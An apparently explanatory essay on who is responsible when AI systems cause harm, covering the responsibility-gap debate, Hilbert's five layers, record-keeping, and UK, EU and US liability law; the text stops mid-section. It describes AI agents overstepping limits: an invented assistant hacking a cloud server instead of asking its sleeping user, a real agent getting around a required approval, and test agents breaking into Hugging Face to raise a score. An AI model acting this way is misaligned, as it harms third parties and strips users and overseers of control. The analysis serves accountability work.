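Official records may name only the reviewer who approved a harmful decision, but other people made choices that led to it. New York City launched a chatbot called MyCity to help residents start and run businesses. According to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, the chatbot told business owners they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips. People at City Hall decided to offer the public a chatbot for advice on the rules, although none of them wrote that answer. Philosophers disagree about whether choices like that make anyone responsible for what the machine then does.

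### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that people often don't have enough control over machines that learn to be responsible for what those machines do. He started from the common idea that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which requires that she knew the relevant facts and was free to choose between alternatives. With ordinary products, it is usually clear who had control. If a man burns his house down with a candle, he is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the man had no reason to expect it.

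A machine that keeps learning after its sale fits neither case. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making her miss an important meeting. Neither the building's owner nor the manufacturer told it to do that, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. A system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so one bad result doesn't show that anyone built it badly. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept harms for which it could not fairly blame anyone.

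One of his examples, similar to the invented hospital's scan tool, is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images when no senior pathologist is available. Its makers accepted more false alarms to miss very few cancers. Matthias thinks the programmer can't justly be held responsible for a false alarm if everyone knew the program's limits. That seems right, but somebody chose the balance between false alarms and missed cancers, and somebody else chose to use the program in a clinic with no senior pathologist. A patient who went through needless treatment could reasonably ask both of them to explain their choices.

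Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, but he calls this "a different point". Many of his critics think the manufacturer's responsibility is the main issue.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. Neither the programmers nor the officer who sent the aircraft chose that target. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless, because it can't suffer. Sparrow believed that fighting a war is wrong unless we can hold someone responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons is wrong.

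One objection is that officers already answer for weapons they can't fully control. An officer who fires an inaccurate gun towards a village can't excuse himself by saying that he didn't choose which house it hit. Sparrow answered that a gun doesn't select its own targets, and that the more a weapon does so, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its selection. But the officer could still deserve blame for sending a weapon he couldn't control to a place where people might surrender.

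### Designing the gap away, or denying it

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven treat the gap as preventable through good design. Their *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) sets two conditions for such control. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the reasons of the people who ought to control it, so that it would act differently if their reasons were different. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and be in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

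A system can track some reasons and miss others. Baum and colleagues describe a self-driving car that brakes and merges exactly when it should, but doesn't respond to its driver's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. At the hospital, tracking would require that someone could adjust the tool to flag more scans if the radiologists decided that missed cancers mattered more than false alarms. Tracing would require someone there to know that the tool does badly on grainy images, and the hospital isn't ready to use it if nobody does.

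These conditions tell designers what to build, but they are less useful after a harm, when a patient whose cancer was missed by a badly designed tool needs to know who is responsible. The natural answer is whoever put the tool into use without meeting the conditions, although that person may not have known enough to see the problem.

Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), he argues that responsibility comes in several forms and that our ways of assigning it are flexible. We blame people, but we also ask them for reasons and expect them to put things right. He thinks these practices can adapt to new technology and might even apply to the machine itself.

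Tigard is right that we can still ask something of people when nobody deserves blame. But Matthias and Sparrow were mostly writing about blame, and Tigard's argument doesn't show that somebody always deserves it.

### What remains when an organisation answers

Suppose the hospital tested its tool properly, the developer disclosed every fault it knew about, and a careful radiologist read every scan. The tool and the radiologist still miss a tumour that almost anyone would have missed. No individual is to blame, but the hospital can explain what happened, compensate the patient and look for ways to do better. Baum and colleagues defend a version of this idea, which they call "strict moral answerability". They argue that someone who sets an AI agent to work has to answer for what it does, even if she wasn't at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions.

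The remaining gap is that the patient may want someone to blame when nobody deserves it. This happened long before AI, for example when a patient had a terrible reaction to a medicine that her doctor was right to prescribe.

The gap is more serious in two situations. One is when a company finds it cheaper to pay for harms than to prevent them. It answers for each harm, but nobody inside it has a reason to change anything. The other is war, where an army can apologise and pay compensation, but the International Criminal Court can try only individuals, and generally only for crimes committed with intent and knowledge. If no one intended the bombing in Sparrow's example, the court may have nobody to convict.

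"Nobody was to blame" should also be the result of an investigation, and not the reason for skipping one.

### Hilbert's five layers

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, an article in the scientific journal PNAS, offers a way to carry out that investigation. He accepts that nobody chooses the exact output of a learning machine, but argues that people make deliberate choices at every stage that shapes it. He sorts these into five layers:

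- Layer 0, the objective: investors and developers choose what the system learns to maximise.
- Layer 1, training: the developer chooses the data, the design and the feedback that corrects the model's behaviour.
- Layer 2, deployment: a company chooses the purpose, the audience, the standing instructions and the safeguards.
- Layer 3, instructions: the user asks for something.
- Layer 4, care after release: users and operators watch for harm and act on it.

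A program that helped US health systems select patients for extra care shows why the objective matters. Its designers used healthcare costs as a stand-in for health needs. Less had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the program underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Even if nobody intended that result, it makes sense to ask who chose costs as the measure and whether they checked what the effects would be.

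At each layer, Hilbert asks whether the party made a deliberate choice, whether that choice contributed to a foreseeable kind of harm, and how much responsibility the party should therefore bear. He thinks of a language model as a die with an astronomical number of sides, and he explains the grading with simpler dice. A company that makes a die with the same number on every side has chosen the result of every roll. The maker of a fair die has chosen only the odds. If five identical rolls in a row would cause damage, about one in every 1,300 sets of five rolls will cause it. The maker should know that this will happen to someone, and should warn users or change the design.

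This is a good reply to the argument about the lift. The manufacturer couldn't have known that the executive would be stuck on a particular morning, but it could have known that a lift designed to reduce the average wait might leave someone waiting far too long, and it could have set a maximum wait.

The reply is weaker where nobody could have foreseen even the kind of harm. Hilbert says that the chain of human intention would break only if a system replaced its objectives with ones that had no human origin, which no existing system can do. But Matthias argued that the people who made these machines lacked the foresight and control that blame requires, and an unbroken chain of choices doesn't supply either. The first layer can also be uninformative, because most language models begin by learning to predict the next piece of text, and that objective is equally behind their good and bad answers.

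Official definitions of AI have become less explicit about who sets a system's objectives. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, points out that in 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined AI systems by their "human-defined objectives". In 2023 it changed this to "explicit or implicit objectives", and a UN scientific panel's definition of July 2026 doesn't mention objectives at all. The 2023 wording has some merit, since a system can pick up aims from its data that nobody wrote down. But an investigator who began with the UN panel's definition could easily forget to ask about Layer 0.

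### The assistant that broke into a server

An invented case in *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) shows how the layers work. The discussion paper, by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), summarises the views of more than 20 members of the country's legal community.

Company Y sells an AI assistant that can operate a computer. Alice tells it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. She has given it access to an online document with her phone number and card details, and she always tells it to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact. At midnight, Z, the cloud company that stores the document, is down for maintenance, so the assistant hacks into Z's servers to get the details. The hack prolongs Z's outage and exposes other people's documents, and some of those people lose money to identity thieves. The assistant's written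 reasoning shows that it considered the hack high-impact and would normally have asked Alice, but she was asleep and the class might fill up.

Hilbert's first layer leads to the company that built the underlying model. If training rewarded the model for finishing tasks and barely penalised it for breaking rules along the way, that could explain why it chose to hack a server rather than miss a class. Only the company's records could confirm this.

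At the training layer, IMDA suggests that the developer could reasonably have trained the model to follow instructions, added safeguards against illegal acts, and told Y which weaknesses remained, such as how often the model fails to ask for confirmation. An investigator would want the pre-release test results. If they showed the model breaking into computers and the developer did not disclose this, that would probably be the worst failing in the case.

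Y was responsible for deployment. It decided to sell the assistant to the public for everyday tasks, and it warned users in its terms that the assistant might take unexpected actions and that they would be responsible for them. That warning isn't evidence that Y tested the assistant. Alice had to rely on the model to obey her request, but Y could have added ordinary software that blocked certain actions until she clicked a button. It is harder to blame the company that supplied the tool for controlling the browser, because the tool carried out the model's commands.

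Alice's instructions were about as careful as anyone could expect. IMDA's group suggested judging her by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". She could have stayed up to watch the assistant, but that would have defeated the purpose of having it book the class for her.

The example does not cover care after release. It would matter a great deal whether another customer had reported a similar break-in a week earlier, and how quickly Y stopped the assistant once it found out.

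Almost all of these questions are for the model's developer and for Y, even though Y's terms make Alice responsible for everything the assistant does. The answers might still show that no one was at fault. IMDA's group considered the possibility that everyone had taken reasonable care and the assistant had hacked Z anyway.

### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

Under English and Singaporean negligence law, a defendant is generally liable only if she could have foreseen the type of harm, but she needn't have foreseen exactly how it would happen. IMDA gives the example of a company whose trading agent causes losses by stealing from other users' accounts. The company might not have foreseen the theft, but it could have foreseen financial losses.

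It is less clear that someone who sells a booking assistant should foresee a cyberattack. Some thought the attack was arguably too extreme a step from everyday tasks. Others replied that everyone knows AI agents are unpredictable, so the unpredictability was itself foreseeable. That reply is too broad, because it would make every possible harm foreseeable.

The technology chief of GovTech, a Singapore government agency, writes in The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* that nobody could have predicted the hack, a claim that would be hard to defend today. IMDA's paper describes a real agent that had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering to approve the change. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way around the approval. A company that knows about that case can foresee that an agent may ignore a rule when the person it should ask is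 unavailable. As more such incidents become public, fewer developers will be able to say they could not have predicted them.

Courts also have to decide whose knowledge counts. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a glitch led automated trading programs to exchange cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The losing side wanted to cancel the trades, arguing that the other side knew they were a mistake. Most of the Singapore judges asked whether the programmer had that knowledge when he wrote the program, and concluded that he didn't. The dissenting judge asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades. The majority's method suits a program that does exactly what its code says, but it would be little use in Alice's case, because no programmer considered whether to hack Z.

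### The records that tracing needs

Many organisations couldn't carry out this kind of investigation because they don't keep the right records. Piernot notes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model's version, the prompt, the settings or the documents it looked up.

Suppose the hospital's tool scores each scan from 0 to 1 and flags any that score at least 0.40. In March, the developer sends an update that raises this threshold to 0.50 to reduce false alarms. In April, a scan with a tumour scores 0.46, so the tool doesn't flag it. If the hospital recorded only "no flag", the error looks like one of the misses that everyone expected. If it recorded the score, the threshold and the version, an investigator can see that the tool would have flagged the scan in February. She can then ask who approved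 the change and whether anyone told the hospital.

| Record | What it can show | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions and updates | Whether the system changed after testing | Developer |
| Settings and thresholds | Who made the system more or less cautious | Developer or deployer |
| The input as the system received it | Whether a scan or document arrived damaged or incomplete | Deployer |
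| Prompts and standing instructions | What people told the system to do | User and deployer |
| Actions that an agent took | What it did, and in what order | Whoever runs the agent |
| Approvals | Who agreed, when, and what they could see | Deployer |
| Test results and fault reports | What the developer knew before the harm | Developer |

An agent's written reasoning is useful, but IMDA warns that it may not accurately describe how the model reached its decision. Investigators can check the reasoning by rerunning the task in an isolated copy of the system and changing one thing at a time. If, to use invented figures, the assistant attacked the server in 30 of 200 runs when Alice was asleep and in none of 200 when she was awake to answer, that would support the reason it gave. If it attacked 30 times in both cases, her being asleep probably had little to do with it. This test applies the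 idea behind tracking to a past event, and it works only if someone has kept the same version of the model.

Records also have to last. The EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. A patient whose tumour was missed may not learn of it for a year, so the hospital should keep its logs for much longer than that.

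Reconstructing decisions is slow even with good records. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Harvard Magazine that one AI agent may divide a task among thousands of others, after which no human can easily work out who or what decided each step. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* points out that an additional AI decision may cost very little to make, but each disputed one may need individual examination. If an agency's benefits system refuses 10,000 claims overnight, 2% of the claimants object, and each case takes three hours to reconstruct, the agency has 600 hours of work to do, which it should take into account before it buys the system.

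### Who has to explain, and who has the evidence

The organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. A bank that refuses a loan because of a credit score may be unable to explain the score, as in the SCHUFA case. When newer scoring software relies on another company's general-purpose model, even the company that calculated the score may not know why the model produced different results for two similar applicants, and the model's developer does not know who the applicants are.

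EU law may make this mismatch more obvious. Once the AI Act's postponed high-risk rules apply, people will be able to ask a deployer to explain the part AI played in certain decisions that significantly affect them, such as a refused loan. But the Act requires deployers to keep only the logs under their control, so a lender could obey that rule and still be unable to give a good explanation.

The hospital could best fix this before signing the contract, by requiring the developer to keep a copy of every version, announce changes to thresholds in advance, and hand over the relevant records within two weeks of a serious incident. A court can sometimes order a developer to disclose its records, but usually only after someone has sued, and by then the developer may have deleted them.

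### Who knew what, and when

An investigation also has to establish when people learned about a problem. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Hilbert, the operator had switched off safety controls to measure what the system could do, and the agents attacked Hugging Face to get a better score.

The attack lasted four and a half days, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face therefore knew about the attack before it could know who was behind it. OpenAI knew that it had switched off the controls, but it did not connect the attack to its test until four days after the disclosure.

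Investigators later recovered records of about 17,600 actions from the attack, in which the agents had used stolen credentials to get into the company's systems. Good logs made it possible to trace the attack afterwards, but they couldn't help stop it unless someone was reading them while it was happening.

OpenAI answered for the incident as a company. It published its report on 26 August, alongside reports by two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research. Thompson would also want to know who decided to run the test without the usual controls, and whose job it was to watch the agents as they ran.

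### When courts assume that the computer is right

Tracing a harm is much harder if a court starts by assuming that the machine worked. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly, so a prosecutor who relies on its records doesn't have to prove that it is reliable until the defendant gives the court some reason to doubt it.

The law used to be stricter. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission recommended repealing it, and Parliament did so in 1999. By then the section was fairly easy to satisfy. In *R v Shephard*, the House of Lords had let a store detective vouch for a shop's computerised tills.

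In 1999, the Post Office began introducing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. The company now known as Fujitsu built the system, which sometimes showed money as missing when it wasn't. Over the next 16 years, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local branches, many of them for theft or false accounting. One of them, Seema Misra, went to prison in 2010 while she was pregnant. Her lawyers had asked repeatedly for more information about Horizon's faults.

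People like Misra needed evidence of those faults to overcome the presumption, but the Post Office and Fujitsu had most of it. The truth came out mainly through a civil case that more than 500 branch operators brought jointly. In 2019 the High Court found that the early version of Horizon was not "remotely robust". The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in a single judgment in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by legislation in 2024.

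The presumption was only part of the problem, because the Post Office also failed to disclose evidence that the existing rules required it to disclose. A different presumption would not have made the Post Office honest, but if prosecutors had needed to prove that Horizon was reliable, holding back its fault records would have weakened their own case.

From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice held a call for evidence on changing the presumption, which did not itself change the law. The main difficulty is deciding which machines a new rule should cover, because hardly anyone wants prosecutors to have to call a software expert every time they rely on a text message or a breathalyser.

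Presuming that an AI system was working properly also does not establish that its output was correct. The hospital's tool misses 10% of cancers even when it is working properly, so a court would still not know whether the tool was right about a particular patient.

### Proposed Rule 707

A proposed rule in the United States would make the party that uses a machine's output in court show that the output is reliable. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that calls an expert has to show that the expert's opinion probably rests on enough facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. But a party might offer a machine's output without calling an expert. For example, a lawyer might show the jury a program's conclusion that the man in a blurry video is the defendant. Proposed Rule 707 would hold that conclusion to the same standard as an expert's opinion. It wouldn't apply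 to simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers.

The Department of Justice opposed the proposal when the drafting committee voted on it. One objection to the rule is that judges can already exclude unreliable evidence under existing rules. Another is that it might encourage lawyers to rely on a machine alone, which the other side can't cross-examine. The rule also wouldn't address faked videos, which raise the separate question of whether evidence is genuine.

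The public could comment on draft Rule 707 until 16 February 2026. The federal judiciary's governing body and the Supreme Court must also approve a new rule of evidence, and Congress then has time to block it. Even without delays, Rule 707 could not take effect before December 2027. If it takes effect, a party that wants to use an AI system's output will often need the developer's test results to show that the system is reliable. A developer that keeps those results secret could lead a court to exclude its own customer's evidence.

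## Dividing liability between developer and deployer

A court that knows what went wrong still has to decide who pays. Suppose the invented hospital's scan tool fails to flag a tumour because of a faulty update, which the hospital installed without testing. The patient needs money for treatment and lost earnings, and the developer and the hospital each want the other to provide it. The law offers four main routes:

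| Route | Who can use it | Against whom | What they have to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | A party to the contract, such as the hospital | The other party, such as the developer | A broken promise that caused a loss |
| Negligence | Someone to whom the defendant owed a duty of care | Whoever was careless | The duty, the carelessness, the cause, and that the harm was foreseeable |
| Strict product liability | An injured person | Mainly the manufacturer | A defect that caused damage |
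| Regulatory duty | Usually a public authority | Whichever party had the duty | A breach of the rule, even if nobody was hurt |

### Contract

The outcome of most disputes between companies will probably depend on what the companies agreed. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce took this view in its July 2026 statement on English law, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. The taskforce has government support and is chaired by a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026).

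If the developer promised that the tool would flag at least 85% of cancers on the hospital's scanners, and it flags 70%, the hospital has to show only the promise, the shortfall and the loss that followed, not that anyone was careless. But the contract may limit what the developer has to pay. If the limit is £50,000 and the hospital has to pay a patient £1,000,000, the hospital could be left to cover £950,000 itself.

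The developer may have the same problem with its own suppliers. It might accept £5 million of liability to hospitals while the company that supplies its general-purpose model accepts almost none. A&O Shearman calls companies in this position the "squeezed middle".

A contract may be a business's only realistic way to recover its losses when an AI system fails. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a retailer whose AI system badly underestimates Christmas demand for a popular product, which costs the retailer millions in sales. The loss is purely financial, without injury or property damage, and English courts are reluctant to compensate such losses in negligence.

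*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that contracts allocate losses between the deployer and the developer but not to the person harmed. A patient usually has no contract to rely on. An NHS patient, for example, has no contract with her hospital or its software supplier.

### Negligence

She can sue for negligence instead. The hospital and its radiologists clearly owe her a duty of care, but it is less certain that the developer does. The taskforce thought that the developer of a specialised scan tool may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to spot.

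According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce also thought that a developer may be more likely to owe a duty if it has sent out updates to deal with dangerous faults. This seems to punish developers for being careful, but A&O Shearman replies that withholding updates is probably riskier, because more people may get hurt and a court may find that the developer owed them a duty anyway.

The company that built the underlying general-purpose model is harder to sue. People use such models for so many purposes that a patient would struggle to show that the company should have foreseen this particular use. The taskforce didn't rule out a claim against a company that creates a "source of danger" by releasing a model without suitable safeguards when it knows that people could misuse it. But it expected such cases to be rare, and compared the company to a knife manufacturer that knows some of its knives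 will be used in violent crimes. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison, since a misused powerful model could do much more damage than a misused knife.

Proving the cause may be harder than proving carelessness. The patient normally has to show that she would have escaped the harm if the defendant had not made the mistake. Suppose the faulty update, a badly maintained scanner and a lost letter each delayed her diagnosis by several weeks, and her cancer spread during those months. Doctors may be unable to say that removing any one delay would have stopped the spread.

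Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that, when several parties have each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm, an English court may accept that each breach "materially contributed" to it. The claimant then doesn't have to show that any one breach was necessary or sufficient by itself. The taskforce saw no reason in principle why courts couldn't apply this rule to AI.

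A separate rule comes from *Fairchild* (2002), a case about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. According to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), scientists could not tell which of several exposures had caused the disease, so the House of Lords held that it was enough for a defendant to have materially increased the risk. Courts have applied this rule only to personal injury. Courts can also draw conclusions against a defendant who failed to keep records, which gives the hospital another reason to log the tool's scores and version numbers.

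A defendant can ask the court to reduce the damages because the injured person was partly at fault (*contributory negligence*). The taskforce's example is a driver who follows an AI-planned route even though he knows it is dangerous and a safer one exists. A patient who trusted her hospital's scan would rarely be at fault in this way, but a company that ignored the developer's warnings could be.

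Claims about false statements can be much simpler. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Jake Moffatt won about C$812, including interest and fees, without having to explain how the chatbot worked or find out who had built it.

The UK taskforce expects English courts to reason similarly. If a business presents its chatbot as communicating under its authority, a court will probably treat the chatbot's statements as the business's own, and is unlikely to attribute them to the developer.

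### When the hospital pays for someone else's mistake

*Vicarious liability* makes one party pay for another's wrong, most often an employer for an employee's. If a radiologist carelessly misuses the scan tool, the hospital will usually have to compensate the patient. But the taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for the tool itself. As Mishcon de Reya explains, a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is liable too, and an AI system is not a legal person.

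This could leave a patient without a claim against the hospital if the tool was faulty but all the staff were careful. A *non-delegable duty* may help her. An organisation still owes such a duty even if it gives the work to somebody else. Examples are an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. The taskforce thought that an NHS trust, the public body that runs a hospital, could be liable for a fault in a diagnostic tool even if it had taken every reasonable step to keep patients safe. The trust could then try to recover money from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978.

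Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) concludes that a hospital trust is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the tool was defective. This helps patients, who can sue a local hospital instead of a software company that may be abroad. The hospital can then try to recover the money from its supplier, but it bears the loss if the supplier cannot pay.

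It is harder to say what should happen when the tool makes an expected error. The invented hospital's tool misses one cancer in ten even when it performs as the developer promised, so such a miss may not count as a fault in the tool. The taskforce's statement does not bind the courts, which have yet to work out how these principles apply to AI.

### Strict liability for defective software

A patient who can't show that the developer was careless may prefer a claim that doesn't require carelessness. In England, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, but the taskforce thinks it generally covers AI only as part of a physical object. According to Clyde & Co's comparison with European law, the Act may cover a smart fridge but is unlikely to cover AI software sold by itself. The patient could therefore probably use the Act if the scan tool came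 built into a new scanner, but probably not if the hospital had downloaded it.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product, whether customers download it or use it over the internet, and counts the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. The Directive applies to products that companies first market or put into service from 9 December 2026, so a tool that went on sale in 2025 falls under the old law.

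A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public is entitled to expect, or as the law requires. A developer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable error in the instructions. Under the Directive's introductory notes, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the harm this causes. The Directive doesn't provide compensation for a missed meeting, but if Matthias's lift caused harm that the Directive covers, its manufacturer could not defend itself by saying that the lift had changed its own settings.

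When a product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts also have to consider whether it failed at that purpose. A patient could argue that this rule covers a cancer detector. The developer could reply that nobody is entitled to expect a detector to find every cancer.

The patient has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which would usually be very difficult with software. The Directive therefore requires a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the patient has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible. She might show, for example, that the developer changed the tool's threshold in March and that the tool missed her tumour in April. The court could then order the developer to produce its tests of the update, while protecting its trade secrets.

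The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence it has to disclose
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use.

If she has established a defect, and her injury is of a kind that typically follows from it, the court must presume that the defect caused the injury. If the technology is so complex that she still faces "excessive difficulties", the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as she shows they are likely. This last presumption matters most in countries such as Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced that a fact is true, not just probable. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

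The developer can't use a contract to limit what it owes the patient, or reduce her compensation by showing that the hospital was careless too. It may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law. If the developer is outside the EU, the patient can claim against whoever imported the tool. The hospital is not normally on the list of those liable, so she would need another basis for a claim against it, such as negligence. But if the hospital substantially modifies the tool without the developer's consent and puts it back into use, it counts as a manufacturer.

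A developer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Countries can exclude or limit this defence, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it while Germany keeps it for most products. A developer can also normally avoid liability if the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. That defence does not cover faulty updates that the developer controls, or its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

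A claimant has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. There is also an overall limit of ten years. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) notes that this limit extends to 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear.

Each country has to write the Directive into its own law, and many were late. When Reed Smith checked in August 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Germany followed on 27 October. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts will also be able to order outsiders, such as suppliers and safety authorities, to hand over evidence. A patient might use this to get records from the company behind the tool's general-purpose model. But outsiders can refuse to reveal their own trade secrets, which may include much of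 what she needs. If an outsider wrongly refuses, the court can penalise it but won't presume the product was defective.

### Harms the Directive leaves out

The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination by themselves, and only individuals can claim. It therefore gives no compensation to a man whose loan application is wrongly rejected by an AI system, or to the retailer with the bad Christmas forecast.

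Some of the Directive's boundaries are odd. If faulty software destroys a laptop that a freelancer uses for both work and family photographs, the Directive covers the laptop but not any lost files that she uses for both, because it excludes data that people use even partly for work.

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove claims based on fault. It would have covered many harms that the product rules leave out, including discrimination. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

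The European Parliament was divided over the withdrawal. Axel Voss, the member in charge of the proposal, criticised the decision, while some of his colleagues thought it premature to add more liability rules before seeing how the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive worked. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, recommended going further than the withdrawn proposal, with strict liability for high-risk systems and a single operator responsible for each.

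Holding a single operator liable would spare victims from working out which of several companies to sue. But that operator would have to pay first, even if another company was mostly to blame, and then try to recover the money from that company.

### Proposals for England

In October 2026 the Law Commission proposed treating software and AI systems as products under English law too. Its plans, set out in the Law Commission's *Product liability*, would also:

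- add online marketplaces and some other intermediaries to the list of those who can be liable
- let courts presume a defect in some cases, unless the defendant proves otherwise
- create a "risk-sharing mechanism" for cases with exceptional difficulties of evidence
- compensate people for destroyed or corrupted data
- extend the overall time limit to 25 years for harm that stays hidden.

The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Law Commission expects to publish its final report late that year. Parliament would then have to change the law. Until it does, an English patient harmed by downloaded software will generally have to prove negligence, or rely on the hospital's non-delegable duty, while a patient in France or Germany may not need to.

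### What the AI Act requires of each party

Under the EU's AI Act, a regulator can act before anyone gets hurt, because it has to show only that a developer or deployer broke a rule that applied to them. For most breaches of the rules on high-risk systems, the fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't compensate an injured patient, but a breach may help her prove a defect under the Product Liability Directive.

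The developer of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, use suitable training data, test its accuracy and write clear instructions. It also has to monitor the system after selling it and correct any faults. The deployer has to follow the instructions and monitor the system in use. If the system becomes dangerous, the deployer has to stop using it and tell the developer. When the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. The two also share the work of human oversight, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains.

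If the instructions say that the tool doesn't work on grainy images and the hospital still uses it on the grainy images from its old scanners, the hospital has broken its duty. The developer has broken its duty if it knew about the problem and left it out of the instructions.

A deployer becomes a provider, with the developer's much heavier duties, if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system
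- substantially modifies a high-risk system, and it remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

A deployer can easily take on a developer's obligations by accident when it changes what a system is used for. A hospital might buy a chatbot that books appointments, then start using it to decide which emergency patients to see first. Emergency triage is on the EU AI Act's high-risk list, so the hospital would have to meet the Act's requirements for developers of high-risk systems, even though it may know almost nothing about how the chatbot works. The original developer would have to give the hospital information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

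Companies can't transfer these duties to private individuals. Someone who asks a chatbot about her own scan at home isn't a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

The EU's 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as the scan tool. According to Clyde & Co, the technical standards and assessment procedures weren't ready. The new product liability rules will apply about a year before the first of these duties. Until the duties apply, a patient who wants to base a claim on a broken safety rule will have to find that rule elsewhere, such as in medical device law.

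### Reaching the developer in the United States

American liability law differs from state to state. California's AB 316 stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, but it doesn't determine who has to pay. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was more at fault. A California hospital, for example, could argue that the developer hid a known weakness and should bear 80% of the blame.

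*Mobley v Workday* tests whether a developer can be liable for its customers' decisions. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring software, and that all of them turned him down. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that the employers made the hiring decisions.

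In July 2024 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, let the main discrimination claims continue. She reasoned that Workday could be acting as the employers' agent if they had handed it the job of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 she preliminarily allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

If Mobley's argument succeeds, a developer that does an employer's work may take on some of the employer's legal duties. The argument would be harder to use against the maker of a spreadsheet, since an employer using one decides for itself which applicants to filter out. The case also concerns a kind of harm that the EU's product rules don't compensate.

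Some campaigners want to use product liability instead. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model state bill for the campaign group Future of Life Institute, would treat the most advanced AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It would also allow joint and several liability across the supply chain. It has no legal force unless a legislature adopts it.

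### When one party cannot pay

Joint and several liability matters most when one of the parties has no money. Suppose the hospital's patient has lost £1,000,000, and a court finds the developer and the hospital equally at fault. If both can pay, each ends up paying £500,000. If the developer is insolvent, the result depends on the rule:

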